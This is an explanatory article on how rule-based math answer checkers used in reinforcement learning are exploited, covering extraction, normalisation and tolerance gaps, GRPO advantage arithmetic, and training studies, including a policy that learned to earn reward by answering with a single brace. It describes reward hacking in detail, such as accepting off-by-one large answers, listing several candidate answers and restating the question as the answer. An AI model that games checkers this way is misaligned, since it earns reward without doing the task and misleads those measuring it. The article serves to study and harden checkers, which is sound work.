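# Late exploits of rule-based math answer checkers in reinforcement learning

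## How a math answer checker rewards a model, and what a late exploit is

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes a response, the program compares its final answer with an answer key, and the training algorithm makes accepted responses more likely and rejected ones less likely. In mathematics, the program is called an *answer checker* (many papers say "verifier"). If the checker mistakenly accepts wrong answers, training reinforces the behavior that produced them, and the model can end up earning rewards without solving the problems, which researchers call reward hacking. A *late exploit* is reward hacking that becomes visible only after a long period of apparently sound training, often hundreds of updates. The usual response is to repair the checker, but it is an open question whether repeated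 repairs ever produce a checker that models can't exploit.

According to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of checker errors, the term RLVR comes from Tülu 3, an open training recipe for language models. The method spread after *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) described using it to train the Chinese company DeepSeek's reasoning models. It is attractive largely because a program can mark millions of responses without anyone grading them by hand.

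### From a response to a reward

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which equals 79.637. Their prompt asks for step-by-step reasoning and a final answer inside \boxed{}, a command in LaTeX, the typesetting language models use for formulas. Suppose the *policy*, the model being trained, writes a few lines of arithmetic and ends with \boxed{79.637}. A *rule-based checker*, which is hand-written code with no language model, turns that text into a 1 or a 0. A typical checker works in four stages and can make a mistake at each.

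The checker first extracts the answer by searching the response for the box and copying its contents. This can go wrong when a response has two boxes or none. Math-Verify, an open-source checker from the company Hugging Face, tries the last match first, according to its description on the software index Ecosyste.ms. A response that states the correct answer, 79.637, and then repeats an intermediate result can therefore lose its reward. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that the choice of extraction method alone can also change benchmark scores on MATH, a standard set of competition problems, by up to 10 points.

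The extracted string is then normalised, which removes anything that does not change the value, such as spaces and dollar signs. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) tested four checker set-ups on reference answers rewritten without changing their mathematical meaning. With Math-Verify's default setting, whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of the wrong rejections among formats the checker is supposed to handle. For example, the checker can accept an expression but reject it when a full stop is added at the end.

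Parsing turns the string into a mathematical object, often with SymPy, a Python library for symbolic algebra, so that the code can compare 1/2 with 0.5. Some checkers skip this; in *JustRL*, He, Qu and colleagues (2025) trained with a lightweight one that uses no symbolic library. A parser can also crash. One set-up in Xin's audit, which compares strings, then numbers, then symbolic expressions, returned a verdict on only 87.3% of the rewrites, and the rest ended in parse exceptions. The training code still has to assign those responses a reward, and if that reward is zero, it penalises a correct answer.

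The equivalence test comes last. Exact equality is too strict for rounded decimals, so some checkers allow a tolerance. The set-up that crashed so often accepts any number within one part in 10,000 of the reference. It accepts 79.64 for the sum above, as a lenient teacher might, but it also accepts 10,001 when the answer is 10,000, which is wrong. Xin found that this checker accepted no off-by-one answers when the reference was below 10,000, and accepted every one it judged when the reference was 10,000 or more. The equivalence test can also be too strict. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows a rule-based checker rejecting 45° for an angle that the answer key gives as π/4.

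### Errors that a policy can use

A *false negative* is a correct answer that the checker rejects, and a *false positive* is a wrong answer that it accepts. Rule-based math checkers make mostly false negatives, which makes them look safe. In tests by Huang and colleagues, about 99% or more of the answers that these checkers accepted were correct.

The kind of error a checker makes matters as well as the rate. Egashira and colleagues separate random errors from systematic ones. A random error occurs regardless of what the response contains, so its rate stays the same throughout training. A systematic error depends on the problem and the response. For example, it may occur when the number is close to the right one or when a certain word appears. The *trigger* is the feature of the response that makes the checker wrongly accept it. A policy can come to produce a trigger more often, so the false-positive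 rate measured before training may be a poor predictor of the rate at the end. An *exploit* is a false positive that the policy produces more and more often because it earns reward.

*Hardening* means changing a checker so that it rejects known false positives. The obvious way to fix the tolerance gap is to require exact equality whenever the reference is a whole number. But hardening can also make a checker reject answers it should accept, such as 79.64 if the programmer requires exact equality for decimals too. Some teams instead use a *model-based checker*, a language model that judges whether an answer matches the reference, or a *hybrid checker*, which passes a rule-based checker's rejections to a model-based one for a second opinion.

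### How the reward reaches the policy

Most of the training runs at issue use group relative policy optimization (GRPO) or a close variant. For each problem the algorithm samples a group of responses, the checker gives each a reward r of 1 or 0, and every response receives an *advantage*:

A = (r − mean) / std

The mean and standard deviation are calculated from the rewards in that one group. The update makes a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, in proportion to the size of the advantage. Guo and colleagues used a version with two further terms that limit how far an update can move the policy.

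Suppose the policy samples eight responses to a problem it cannot solve. All eight are wrong, but one contains a trigger and the checker accepts it. The mean reward is 1/8, or 0.125, and the standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875), about 0.33. The accepted response gets an advantage of (1 − 0.125)/0.33, about +2.65, and each of the other seven gets about −0.38. (Code that computes the standard deviation with seven in the denominator instead of eight gives +2.47 and −0.35.) The algorithm has no other information about the answers, so it treats the false positive exactly as it would a rare correct solution.

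If the checker accepts all eight responses or rejects all eight, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing. Otherwise, if it accepts a share p of the group, each accepted response has an advantage of √((1−p)/p) and each rejected one has an advantage of −√(p/(1−p)), as *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) sets out.

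| Accepted, out of eight | Each accepted response | Each rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none |

GRPO therefore reinforces an exploit most strongly on problems the policy cannot yet solve. If the same false positive appears in a group with six correct responses and one wrong one, seven of the eight pass, and the false positive gets an advantage of +0.38, a seventh of what it got as the only passing response. Some variants of GRPO leave out the division by the standard deviation, which makes the two advantages 0.875 and 0.125 but keeps the same ratio. The policy also gains nothing by cheating on the easy problem, since a correct answer earns the same reward.

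This applies to single responses. *Group Entropy-Controlled Policy Optimization* (2026) shows algebraically that the summed positive advantage of a whole group is largest when half its responses pass, so problems of medium difficulty move the policy more in total. But in those groups, correct answers can share the credit. On a hard problem, as *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026) puts it, the gradient rests on the one or two responses that happened to succeed, and if those passed through a gap in the checker, the exploit gets all the credit. A single accidental pass will probably have little effect after many updates, but a trigger that works on problem after problem is reinforced each time.

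There is some evidence of the expected pattern. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave logic puzzles to finished models and counted 40 answers that gamed the checker on the ten easier difficulty levels, against 458 on the ten harder ones. This fits the algebra but doesn't show that it is the cause. Genuine attempts also fail more often on hard puzzles, which creates more opportunities for shortcuts, whatever their origin.

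### What counts as a documented late exploit

Engineers cannot detect an exploit from the training reward curve alone, because an exploit can raise the curve just as learning does. Suppose a policy solves 40% of its problems and triggers a flaw in the checker on one in five of the rest. The *checker reward*, the average reward from the checker used in training, is 0.52. The *oracle reward*, the average reward that a more trustworthy judge outside the training loop would give the same responses, is 0.40. If the policy starts triggering the flaw more often, the checker reward rises while the oracle reward stays at 0.40.

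A perfect oracle is easy to write for sums, but for other problems researchers need a stand-in. Huang and colleagues sampled responses to 1,000 training problems at each checkpoint (a saved copy of the policy) and had OpenAI's model GPT-4o judge them. In an earlier comparison on 1,000 examples, GPT-4o had agreed closely with two human annotators, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.93 (1 is perfect agreement). Helff and colleagues used a second, stricter piece of code. Either kind of stand-in could be wrong, and Gupta and Joshi list guarding the oracle itself against hacking among the field's open problems.

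People use "the model hacked the verifier" for quite different events. For a case to bear on whether patching works, it should pass four tests:

1. The checker was rule-based. Language models that grade answers have weaknesses of their own, and a failure there says little about hand-written code.
2. Somebody had already hardened it. That unrepaired code contains gaps will surprise no one; an exploit that comes after a repair is the interesting event.
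3. The false positive grew with training. A steady trickle of wrongly accepted answers is noise, and the policy may never have learned anything from it.
4. An independent judge showed it, through an oracle reward that fell behind the checker reward or through people who read the responses.

Much of the literature cannot pass all four, often by design. Xin ran no training, so we know that the gap that accepted 10,001 exists, but not whether a policy would find and use it. Egashira and colleagues planted gaps in a correct checker. Their runs show what training does with an existing gap, but they don't measure how often ordinary checkers contain one that a policy can reach. Only the remaining kind of evidence, a gap that a policy found unaided in an ordinary run, can meet the full standard.

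### Reading step counts

Calling an exploit "late" also requires a unit of training time. A *training step* is one update of the policy from a batch of *rollouts*, the responses it generates during training. Batch sizes differ greatly between studies, and papers count steps differently. Guo and colleagues generate 8,192 responses at a time, split them into 16 batches, and count the update from each batch as a step. Huang and colleagues generate 8,192 responses per iteration, and an exploit of their hybrid checker appeared near iteration 450. By that iteration, their run had generated as many responses as Guo and colleagues' DeepSeek run had by step 7,200.

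| Run | Rollouts per step | Steps | Total rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egashira and colleagues, decimal sums | 64 × 4 = 256 | 500 | 128,000 |
| Guo and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 32 × 16 = 512 | 10,400 | 5.3 million |
| He and colleagues, JustRL on a DeepSeek model | 256 × 8 = 2,048 | 4,380 | 9.0 million |
| Huang and colleagues, up to the exploit | 1,024 × 8 = 8,192 | 450 | 3.7 million |
| BroRL, from figures in He and colleagues | 128 × 512 = 65,536 | 191 | at least 12.5 million |

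The first and fourth rows have similar step counts but differ by a factor of almost 30 in rollouts. This difference matters most for rare triggers. A trigger that occurs in one of every 100,000 responses would appear about once in 390 steps of the decimal-sum runs and about once in 12 iterations of the Huang run. A report of "no exploit in 500 steps" therefore means very little without the batch size. The number of updates also matters, because each update can move the policy only so far and a run with few updates has few chances to amplify what it found.

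### Why rule-based checkers looked safe in early 2025

Guo and colleagues used rule-based rewards for mathematics, code and logic instead of neural reward models (networks trained to score responses). They had observed that neural reward models are susceptible to reward hacking in large-scale reinforcement learning, and retraining such models takes computing power and complicates the pipeline. They had no rule for general qualities such as helpfulness, so they used preference-based rewards for these, but only in the last 400 steps of a 1,700-step stage, because more steps with such a reward might lead to hacking.

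Others make stronger claims for rules. Gupta and Joshi note that the paper on PRIME, a training method that also scores individual reasoning steps, calls exact match unhackable, and that an earlier survey presents RLVR as effectively eliminating reward hacking. The DeepSeek observation doesn't support claims that strong. It concerned neural reward models, and it gives a good reason to prefer rules to them. Calling a rule-based checker unhackable requires knowing that it has no gap within a policy's reach, and a checker that accepts 10,001 in place of 10,000 is unlikely to meet that standard.

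## Known gaps in answer checkers: malformed LaTeX, loose tolerances and multiple answers

Researchers and software maintainers have found gaps at every stage of rule-based answer checkers. Most of the evidence comes from audits, in which someone reads the checker's code or runs it on chosen inputs. The table lists examples and the kind of evidence for each.

| Stage | Response | Reference | Wrong verdict | Evidence |
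|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parsing | `\boxed{a^2}} $`, read as a | a² | Rejects | Audit by hand; verdict inferred |
| Normalisation | 5 dollars | 5 cents | Accepts | Code |
| Normalisation | 62° | 62 | Rejects | Audit of a checker used in training |
| Equivalence | 10,001 | 10,000 | Accepts | Automated audit |
| Equivalence | 2x + 1 < 5, copied from the question | (−∞, 2) | Accepts, unless the checker has a guard | Documentation |
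| Extraction | `\boxed{1}`, withdrawn, then `\boxed{2}` | 1, 2 | Accepts | Release notes; verdict inferred |

None of these examples comes from a policy that had learned to exploit the gap. The gaps differ in how much they would help such a policy. A policy that writes "dollars" for "cents" still has to find the number, whereas one that copies the question doesn't have to solve the problem.

### Parsing: a malformed box can change the answer

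*Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company Skywork AI chose a checker for training its open reasoning models. The team compared five that were available at the time: the original checker for the MATH benchmark (as packaged in verl, an open-source reinforcement learning library), Math-Verify, and the checkers from three other model-training projects, PRIME, Qwen2.5 and DeepScaleR. They first examined by hand how well each program parsed and judged answers to a small set of problems.

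The Qwen2.5 checker tended to lose information. In the report's example, a response ends in `\boxed{a^2}} $`, with an extra closing brace and a stray dollar sign. The parser drops the exponent, leaving `a` instead of `a²`.

Losing the exponent could cause either kind of error. If the reference is a², the checker compares it with a and rejects a correct answer. If the reference is a, the checker accepts a², which is wrong. He and colleagues at Skywork report the lost exponent but not whether the checker accepted the answer, so both errors are inferred from the parse. The false positive would be hard for a policy to exploit, because it would still have to find the correct answer before adding the unwanted exponent and the stray brace.

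Other code handles the same string differently. NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.environments.dapo_math_verifier* (2025) contains a checker adapted from the one for DAPO, an openly published reinforcement learning recipe. The checker's strict mode counts opening and closing braces, stops when they balance, and recovers `a^2`. Its default mode strips the box with a pattern that runs to the last closing brace. This leaves `a^2}`, which doesn't match the reference, so the checker rejects the answer. Depending on the code, the same typing error can therefore lose the exponent, do no harm or deny the policy its reward.

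The Skywork team also saw the PRIME checker stall occasionally, and dropped both it and the Qwen2.5 checker. They ran the others on a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's responses to part of NuminaMath-1.5, a large collection of competition problems, and combined the results with human judgments. The MATH and DeepScaleR checkers made more errors of both kinds than Math-Verify. The report gives no error rates, so the comparison shows little beyond which checkers did better.

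The final Skywork reward function first parses the response's answer with Math-Verify and accepts it if the resulting string is identical to the reference. Otherwise, it runs Math-Verify's equivalence test. The Skywork team found that they had to wrap the reference in `\boxed{}` before this test, because parsing it without the box could change the expression. A wrongly parsed reference is potentially worse than a wrongly parsed response, because it affects every response to that problem throughout training.

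Some checkers repair malformed LaTeX by design. According to its documentation, Hugging Face's *Math-Verify* can read a fraction command followed by a bare "13" as 1/3. This is useful for grading a finished model, where the aim is to find out whether its answer is right. For training rewards, Hugging Face recommends turning off the repair of malformed operators so that the model has to produce fully valid LaTeX.

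### Normalisation: discarding too much, or too little

The programmer has to decide in advance which differences normalisation should remove. In its default mode, the DAPO checker deletes a list of words, including "dollars", "cents", "hours", "minutes", "km" and "cm", from both the response and the reference, then compares what remains. So "5 dollars" and "5 cents" both become 5, and the checker accepts one for the other. It also deletes "square", so it can't distinguish 5 square feet from 5 feet.

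A policy gains little from these errors because the number still has to be right. It could gain more from another gap in the same function, which keeps only the text after the last equals sign so that "x = 5" matches a reference of 5. If the reference is "x = 3, y = 5", both it and the response "x = 100, y = 5" reduce to 5, and the response passes. A policy trained on simultaneous equations could therefore earn its reward by solving for only the last variable. This follows from NVIDIA's code, but it matters only if the training set contains references in that form. Using only problems with single-number answers would prevent the exploit without changing the checker.

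Math-Verify also removes units, turning "10 cm" into 10. Xin found that checkers differ widely in how they handle units. When the audit added a unit to a correct answer, Math-Verify accepted it every time in its LaTeX setting and half the time in its plain-expression setting. Xin treats these differences as undocumented design choices rather than defects, which seems fair. Ignoring units is sensible when the question specifies the unit, but it is an error when choosing the unit is part of the problem.

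Removing too little from an answer causes false negatives. In one set of training runs, described below, the checker didn't remove a degree sign, so it rejected 62° when the reference was 62.

### Equivalence: a tolerance that grows with the answer

The best-measured false positive comes from Xin's audit, which applied 43 kinds of rewriting to 4,990 reference answers, 2,000 of them synthetic. A checker must accept the rewrites that preserve an answer's meaning and reject those that change it. Because the correct verdict for each rewrite was known in advance, Xin could collect 307,420 verdicts without a human judge. Most studies of checkers instead collect model responses and ask people or a stronger model to decide which are correct.

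Simple arithmetic explains why one of the four checkers, a cascade of string, numerical and symbolic comparisons, accepts 10,001 for 10,000. Its numerical stage accepts an answer a for a reference r if

|a − r| ≤ 0.0001 × |r|

If an answer is one too high, the left-hand side is 1, so the inequality becomes 1 ≤ r/10,000. This holds when r is at least 10,000.

| Reference | Largest error allowed | Whole numbers accepted |
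|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 100 only |
| 9,000 | 0.9 | 9,000 only |
| 10,000 | 1 | 9,999 to 10,001 |
| 25,000 | 2.5 | 24,998 to 25,002 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 999,900 to 1,000,100 |

The measurements match the arithmetic. The cascade returned a verdict on 1,287 off-by-one answers. It rejected all 1,081 with a reference answer below 10,000 and accepted all 206 with a larger one, so the overall false-positive rate of 16.0% describes neither group. The gap can never appear on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, but it could affect nearly every problem in a set of counting problems with large answers.

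The gap would save a policy a little work. For example, 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, and the tolerance allows an error of about 105, so a response of 1,048,500 passes. The policy could learn to stop multiplying once it had the first few digits, but it would still need a method accurate enough to fall within the tolerance. Before the audit, Egashira and colleagues had deliberately added a tolerance to an arithmetic checker to see how it would affect training.

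Tightening the relative tolerance ε raises the reference value at which off-by-one answers start to pass, which is about 1/ε, but does not eliminate the problem. A code sample in NVIDIA's *Equivalence Match*, a guide to writing checkers, uses 10⁻⁶, which raises this threshold from 10,000 to 1,000,000. The sample also allows an absolute error of 10⁻⁶ to handle references close to zero, so an answer of 0 passes when the reference is 0.0000004. NVIDIA advises programmers to set tolerances from the units and precision of the task instead of using one constant everywhere, and to test each checker on near misses that it must reject.

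None of the other three checkers accepted an off-by-one answer at any size. The table also shows the share of correct rewrites each checker accepted.

| Checker in Xin's audit | Correct rewrites accepted | Off-by-one answers accepted, reference 10,000 or more |
|---|---|---|
| String normaliser from DeepSeek-Math | 95.2% | 0% |
| String, number and symbol cascade | 87.3% | 100% |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX setting | 79.9% | 0% |
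| Math-Verify, plain-expression setting | 53.8% | 0% |

The string normaliser, the simplest program, did best on both measures. Its scores somewhat overstate its performance, because Xin scored each checker only on the kinds of answers it is meant to handle. The string normaliser isn't designed for sets or unreduced fractions, and it rejected all of those Xin tried. It also rejected every boxed answer, since it relies on another program to extract the answer from the box. Still, the result is evidence against the assumption that symbolic algebra makes a checker more reliable. On the pairs that both could handle, the string normaliser and the cascade disagreed only 0.4% of the time.

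The two Math-Verify settings disagreed on 49.9% of the correct rewrites, so readers can't tell which checker supplied the rewards if a paper names only the library. Xin recommends also reporting the version, the extraction setting and the supporting parser software.

### Equivalence: handing the question back as the answer

Symbolic comparison can create a gap that string comparison doesn't have. Suppose a problem asks for the solution of 2x + 1 < 5 and the reference answer is the interval (−∞, 2). If the model just repeats the inequality as its answer, a checker powerful enough to solve it will accept this, because the inequality and the interval describe the same set of numbers.

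Hugging Face's Math-Verify accepts an interval when the reference is an inequality, but by default it rejects an inequality when the reference is an interval. The documentation explains that a model could otherwise learn to output the unsolved inequality and "simply reward hack such samples". Programmers can turn off this restriction with an option.

The restriction makes Math-Verify reject some correct answers, such as 1 < x < 2 when the reference is (1, 2). Hugging Face's *Releases* lists comparison of inequalities with sets as an addition in version 0.4.0, which allowed the library to recognise more correct answers. The same comparison makes the unsolved question look correct, so a change that removes false negatives can require a new rule against false positives. Hugging Face describes what a model could learn but cites no run in which one did, so the maintainer closed this gap as a precaution.

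### Extraction: the multi-answer trick

A checker that accepts a response if any of several candidate answers matches the reference rewards guessing. Suppose a policy is unsure of a problem, and its three best candidates have probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 of being correct. If it commits to the best one, its expected reward is 0.3. If it lists all three and any match counts, its expected reward is

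0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.6

The reward has doubled, but the policy is no better at mathematics. In GRPO, a response that lists candidates will pass more often than the single-answer responses in its group, so training will favour listing. Longer lists will pass more often still. On an AIME problem, a response containing every whole number from 0 to 999 would always pass, if it fitted the length limit.

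Accepting multiple answers is a more dangerous gap than the loose tolerance. A policy can exploit it on every problem with a guessable answer, without needing a particular number or a LaTeX error. The exploit helps most on the hard problems where GRPO reinforces a lone success most strongly. Training can also build on existing behavior, because models often give an answer, reconsider it and give another.

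Whether a response can earn credit by listing several answers depends on how the checker handles them. Math-Verify looks for the most specific answer formats first. If several pieces of text match a format, it works backward from the last one and returns the first it can convert into a mathematical expression. A response with `\boxed{12}` followed by an unrelated `\boxed{15}` should therefore count as 15. If the parser can't read the second box, however, the search can go back to 12, and the response can earn credit for an answer it had replaced. This error doesn't reward listing answers, because Math-Verify compares only one candidate with the reference answer.

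An earlier version handled separate boxes differently. In an example from the Hugging Face release notes, the library parsed "\boxed{1} ahhh no it's \boxed{2}" as the pair 1, 2. Version 0.4.1, released on 4 February, fixed this. The notes don't list the resulting verdicts, but with a reference of 2, the checker would probably have rejected a correct answer because it was comparing a pair with a single number. With a reference of 1, 2, it would probably have accepted the response even though the response had replaced 1 with 2. The flaw didn't allow the full trick, since the pair 1, 2 doesn't match a reference of 1 or of 2.

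Joining candidate answers into a set can be a defence against hedging. Many problems have two correct answers, such as the roots of a quadratic, and a checker has to accept "1 or 2" for those. If it reads "12 or 15" as the set {12, 15} and requires the whole set to match, a policy that hedges on a problem with one answer gets no reward. But it is difficult to decide which boxes belong together. Hugging Face changed how boxes are handled in versions 0.4.0, 0.4.1, 0.5.2, 0.7.0 and 0.8.0, released between 4 February and 2 July. At least three of those changes concerned multiple boxes or boxes with several values. The release notes don't link any of the changes to a training run, and parsing bugs are a simpler explanation than exploits.

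Code that calls an equivalence-checking library can reopen the multiple-answer gap, even if the library's equivalence test is perfect. NVIDIA's guide to equivalence checkers includes sample code that takes lists of candidates from the reference and the response, compares every pair, and reports a match if any pair agrees. This is harmless if the list contains two readings of the same answer, such as its text and its parsed form. But if a different extraction setting puts two different answers from the response in the list, the code accepts the response when either one is correct, which rewards guessing.

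The same guide tells programmers to use the last answer marker, so that the checker doesn't mistake a number from the intermediate reasoning for the answer, and to test responses with several markers. Yet its sample for multiple-choice questions searches for "Answer:" followed by a letter and keeps the first match. If a model writes "Answer: B" and then corrects it to "Answer: C", the sample would grade the response as B. NVIDIA describes the sample as condensed, so the full program may behave differently, but anyone who copies the sample would also copy this behavior.

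Checkers can also extract the wrong answer from responses to multiple-choice problems. Hugging Face advises against combining Math-Verify's search for answer letters with its other searches, because the letter search often finds a stray A, B, C or D in the text. A checker with this fault could give credit for option A to a response that only used "A" as an article at the start of a sentence.

Extraction is often permissive because strict extraction can miss correct answers. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* lists correct answers that an earlier public ranking of models had marked wrong. One response ended by saying that a perimeter was 14 + 7√2 inches, and another said that a man had `\boxed{5}` cars. The old extractor found no answer in either. (The same list gives Math-Verify's reading of a boxed 41 as 4, which is either a typo or an extraction error.) Hugging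 Face says that strict formats and limited parsing can, in extreme cases, lower a model's measured score by 40 points. A developer who has seen such a drop will want to search more of the response, which also produces more candidate answers.

### Strict last-box extraction and its cost

The strict mode of the DAPO checker removes nearly all of these gaps. It takes the last box in the final 100 characters of the response and compares its contents with the reference character by character. It allows no numerical tolerance, does no algebra and deletes no units. It therefore rejects 10,001 when the reference is 10,000, and it rejects a list of candidates unless the reference is exactly the same list.

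With this rule, a wrong answer can pass only if the reference is wrong or too incomplete to identify the right answer. The rule takes a few lines of code and comes close to eliminating false positives. Its only drawback is that it rejects some correct answers.

| End of the response | Reference | Why strict mode rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| `\boxed{0.5}` | `\frac{1}{2}` | Different characters |
| `\boxed{5,3}` | `3,5` | Different order |
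| `\boxed{3}` and `\boxed{5}` | `3,5` | Reads only the last box |
| `\boxed{12}` and 91 more characters | `12` | Part of the box lies outside the last 100 characters |
| A boxed answer of 159 characters | The same answer | The box can't fit in 100 characters |

The last row has a real example. According to a comment in NVIDIA's code, the longest answer in MATH-500, a 500-problem selection from the MATH benchmark, has 159 characters, so the checker's default mode reads the last 300 characters. In strict mode, no response to that problem could earn a reward.

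Some of these false rejections should become rarer during training. If a policy sometimes stops after the boxed answer and sometimes adds a long closing remark, only the short endings earn rewards, so the remarks should become less frequent. Other false rejections will persist because the policy has no access to the reference answer. It can't predict whether a particular answer key uses 1/2 or 0.5 unless the problem specifies a form or the training set follows a convention. Strict matching therefore rejects correct answers more often when they are expressions than when they are whole numbers. JustRL (He, Qu and colleagues) compared training with a strict checker and a more permissive one.

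The default DAPO mode reads the text after the last "Answer:" and normalises it before comparing strings. A hedge such as "12 or 15" becomes "12or15" and fails the comparison, without any special rule against hedging. But a response that gives `\boxed{12}` and never writes "Answer:" also fails, even if its mathematics is correct. A model that habitually uses boxes would have to change its format before it was rewarded.

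Better extraction rules cannot fix a flawed problem. Skywork researchers (He et al.) found training problems with missing text, such as "Which number is greater than 0.7", which had no options to choose from, and an incomplete question about how many parts five spheres divide space into. These problems had passed the difficulty filter, so a model had matched the reference answer at least once in 16 attempts. The researchers suggest that the models had trained on similar examples or that the answers were easy to guess. A checker can therefore compare every response with the key correctly and still reward only memory or luck. To remove such problems, the researchers had two language models judge each one 16 times and kept those with at least 9 favourable votes out of 32, which eliminated between 1,000 and 2,000 problems.

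### What happened when flawed checkers were used in training

There is much less evidence from training than from audits. None of the work described in this section documents, with a step number and an oracle reward, a model exploiting a hardened final-answer checker late in a run. Xin points to a preregistered experiment by Zhang (2026) that compared leaky and hardened tests for programming tasks and found bounded effects. Programming tests work differently from answer checkers, so the result may not carry over to mathematics.

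The Skywork project's longest run, for a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, lasted 2,160 steps and generated about 9.2 million responses. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems rose from 55.5% for the starting model to 69.8%. This shows that the model learned some real mathematics, but it is weak evidence about whether the model exploited gaps in the checker. AIME answers are small whole numbers, the easiest kind to check, and the model could improve on them while also exploiting checker errors on training problems with sets, intervals or long expressions. Detecting that would require an oracle reward on the training problems.

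*Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage* (Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban, 2026) describes a defect found in a checker that had already supplied training rewards. The team trained five copies of a model that reads text and images, differing only in random seed, for 500 steps each on 400 geometry problems. The checker's normalisation didn't remove a typeset degree mark, so the checker rejected the correct answer 62° when the reference was 62.

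The team corrected the checker and rescored 57,600 stored responses. The correction changed 237 verdicts (0.4%), all from incorrect to correct. Because the defect produced only false negatives, the policy couldn't use it to earn undeserved rewards, but it did have an incentive to stop writing degree marks. Cakiroglu and colleagues point out that a policy can change its formatting during training, so the same defect can affect a trained model and its starting point differently. The trained model might then score higher on geometry just because it had stopped writing degree marks.

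The share of affected responses may also understate how common the error was at the start of training. The rescored responses came mostly from trained models, and training may have already discouraged degree marks, leaving fewer to count. The researchers used the corrected checker for all evaluations and later training runs, but kept the five original policies, which had been trained on rewards from the defective checker.

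## Qwen2.5-7B under a rule-based and a hybrid checker: an exploit near step 450

The unrecognised degree mark changed only 0.4% of verdicts. On harder training data, rule-based checkers reject a far larger share of correct answers, and a common fix is to let a language model overrule the rejections. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) measured these rejections in *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers* (later revised and retitled *From Accuracy to Robustness*), then trained the same policy with and without the fix. In one of the runs with the fix, the policy learned to earn rewards by answering with a single brace.

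### How many correct answers the rules reject

The static test, done without training, covered three rule-based checkers: the MATH checker packaged in verl, the Qwen-Math checker and Math-Verify. Huang and colleagues drew 1,000 problems from each of four datasets used for reinforcement learning, collected responses from several models, and had GPT-4o label each response against the reference answer. They reported *precision* (the share of accepted answers that are correct), which false positives lower, and *recall* (the share of correct answers that the checker accepts), which false negatives lower.

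The table gives recall on responses from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a strong open reasoning model.

| Checker | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| verl | 92% | 86% | 89% | 78% |
| Qwen-Math | 95% | 94% | 94% | 86% |
| Math-Verify | 95% | 94% | 95% | 88% |

Precision rounds to 100% in eleven of these twelve combinations and is 98.8% in the other, Math-Verify on Skywork-OR1. So the rules almost never accept a wrong answer, but the verl checker rejects more than a fifth of the correct ones on Skywork-OR1. These conditions favour the rules, since all four sets have short answers and most were selected to be easy for rules to check. Gupta and Joshi report that the study found recall of only 35% to 58% on general-science questions.

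The precision figures need some care because they come from finished models that had no incentive to fool the checker. The off-by-one gap that Xin found shows how little such a sample can guarantee. A checker that accepts every near miss above 10,000 and none below it will score almost perfectly on any sample with few large answers, but training could still lead a policy to the answers that the sample missed.

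Recall also falls as the answering model gets stronger. Math-Verify accepted about 92% of correct answers from the two DeepSeek reasoning models and a larger share from weaker models. Huang and colleagues explain that strong models solve complex problems that weak models can't, and the rules misjudge some of those answers. The checker may therefore become less accurate as reinforcement learning makes the policy stronger.

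### What false negatives cost

Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, found the same weakness on a larger scale. They had a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model answer each of the more than 250,000 problems in Big-Math four times. Two language models then reviewed 226,000 boxed answers that the PRIME checker had rejected, and an answer counted as a false negative only if both judged it correct. This gave 87,000 false negatives, or 38.5% of the rejections, and a manual check of 200 found one mistake. (The paper's abstract wrongly describes the 38.5% as a share of all responses.) The most common cause was ordinary language in the answer or the reference. For example, one model answer was "odd" where the reference was "Any odd number of participants".

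In GRPO, a false negative is most harmful when it rejects the only correct answer in a group, because the policy then learns nothing from the problem. Early in the training runs by Xu and colleagues, the PRIME checker found no correct response for about 50% of problems, while the language models found none for 35%. So on roughly 15% of problems, the policy had produced a correct answer but received no credit.

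The proposed fix, TinyV, is a 1.5-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned to output "True" or "False" for whether a rejected answer is correct. The training code runs it only when the PRIME checker rejects a response, which adds about 6% to the training time. With Qwen2.5-7B as the policy, average accuracy on four benchmarks rose from 51.82% to 54.46%.

Most of that gain comes from one benchmark.

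| Benchmark | PRIME checker alone | With TinyV | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| HardVerify-Math | 58.64% | 68.68% | +10.04 |
| MATH | 72.40% | 73.40% | +1.00 |
| AMC | 44.58% | 43.37% | −1.21 |
| Olympiad | 31.65% | 32.40% | +0.75 |

Xu and colleagues built HardVerify-Math from questions whose correct answers the PRIME checker tends to reject. The average gain on the other three benchmarks is 0.18 points. This suggests that TinyV helps a policy learn problems with hard-to-check answers, which is worthwhile, but it is weak evidence that TinyV improves mathematical ability in general.

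The gain is also weak evidence of safety. Gupta and Joshi point out that TinyV's false-positive rate is unreported. The runs were also short enough that a slow exploit could easily have gone unseen. Twelve passes through 5,000 problems, with 8 responses per problem each time, make 480,000 rollouts, about an eighth of what the policy in the Huang experiment generated before its exploit became visible.

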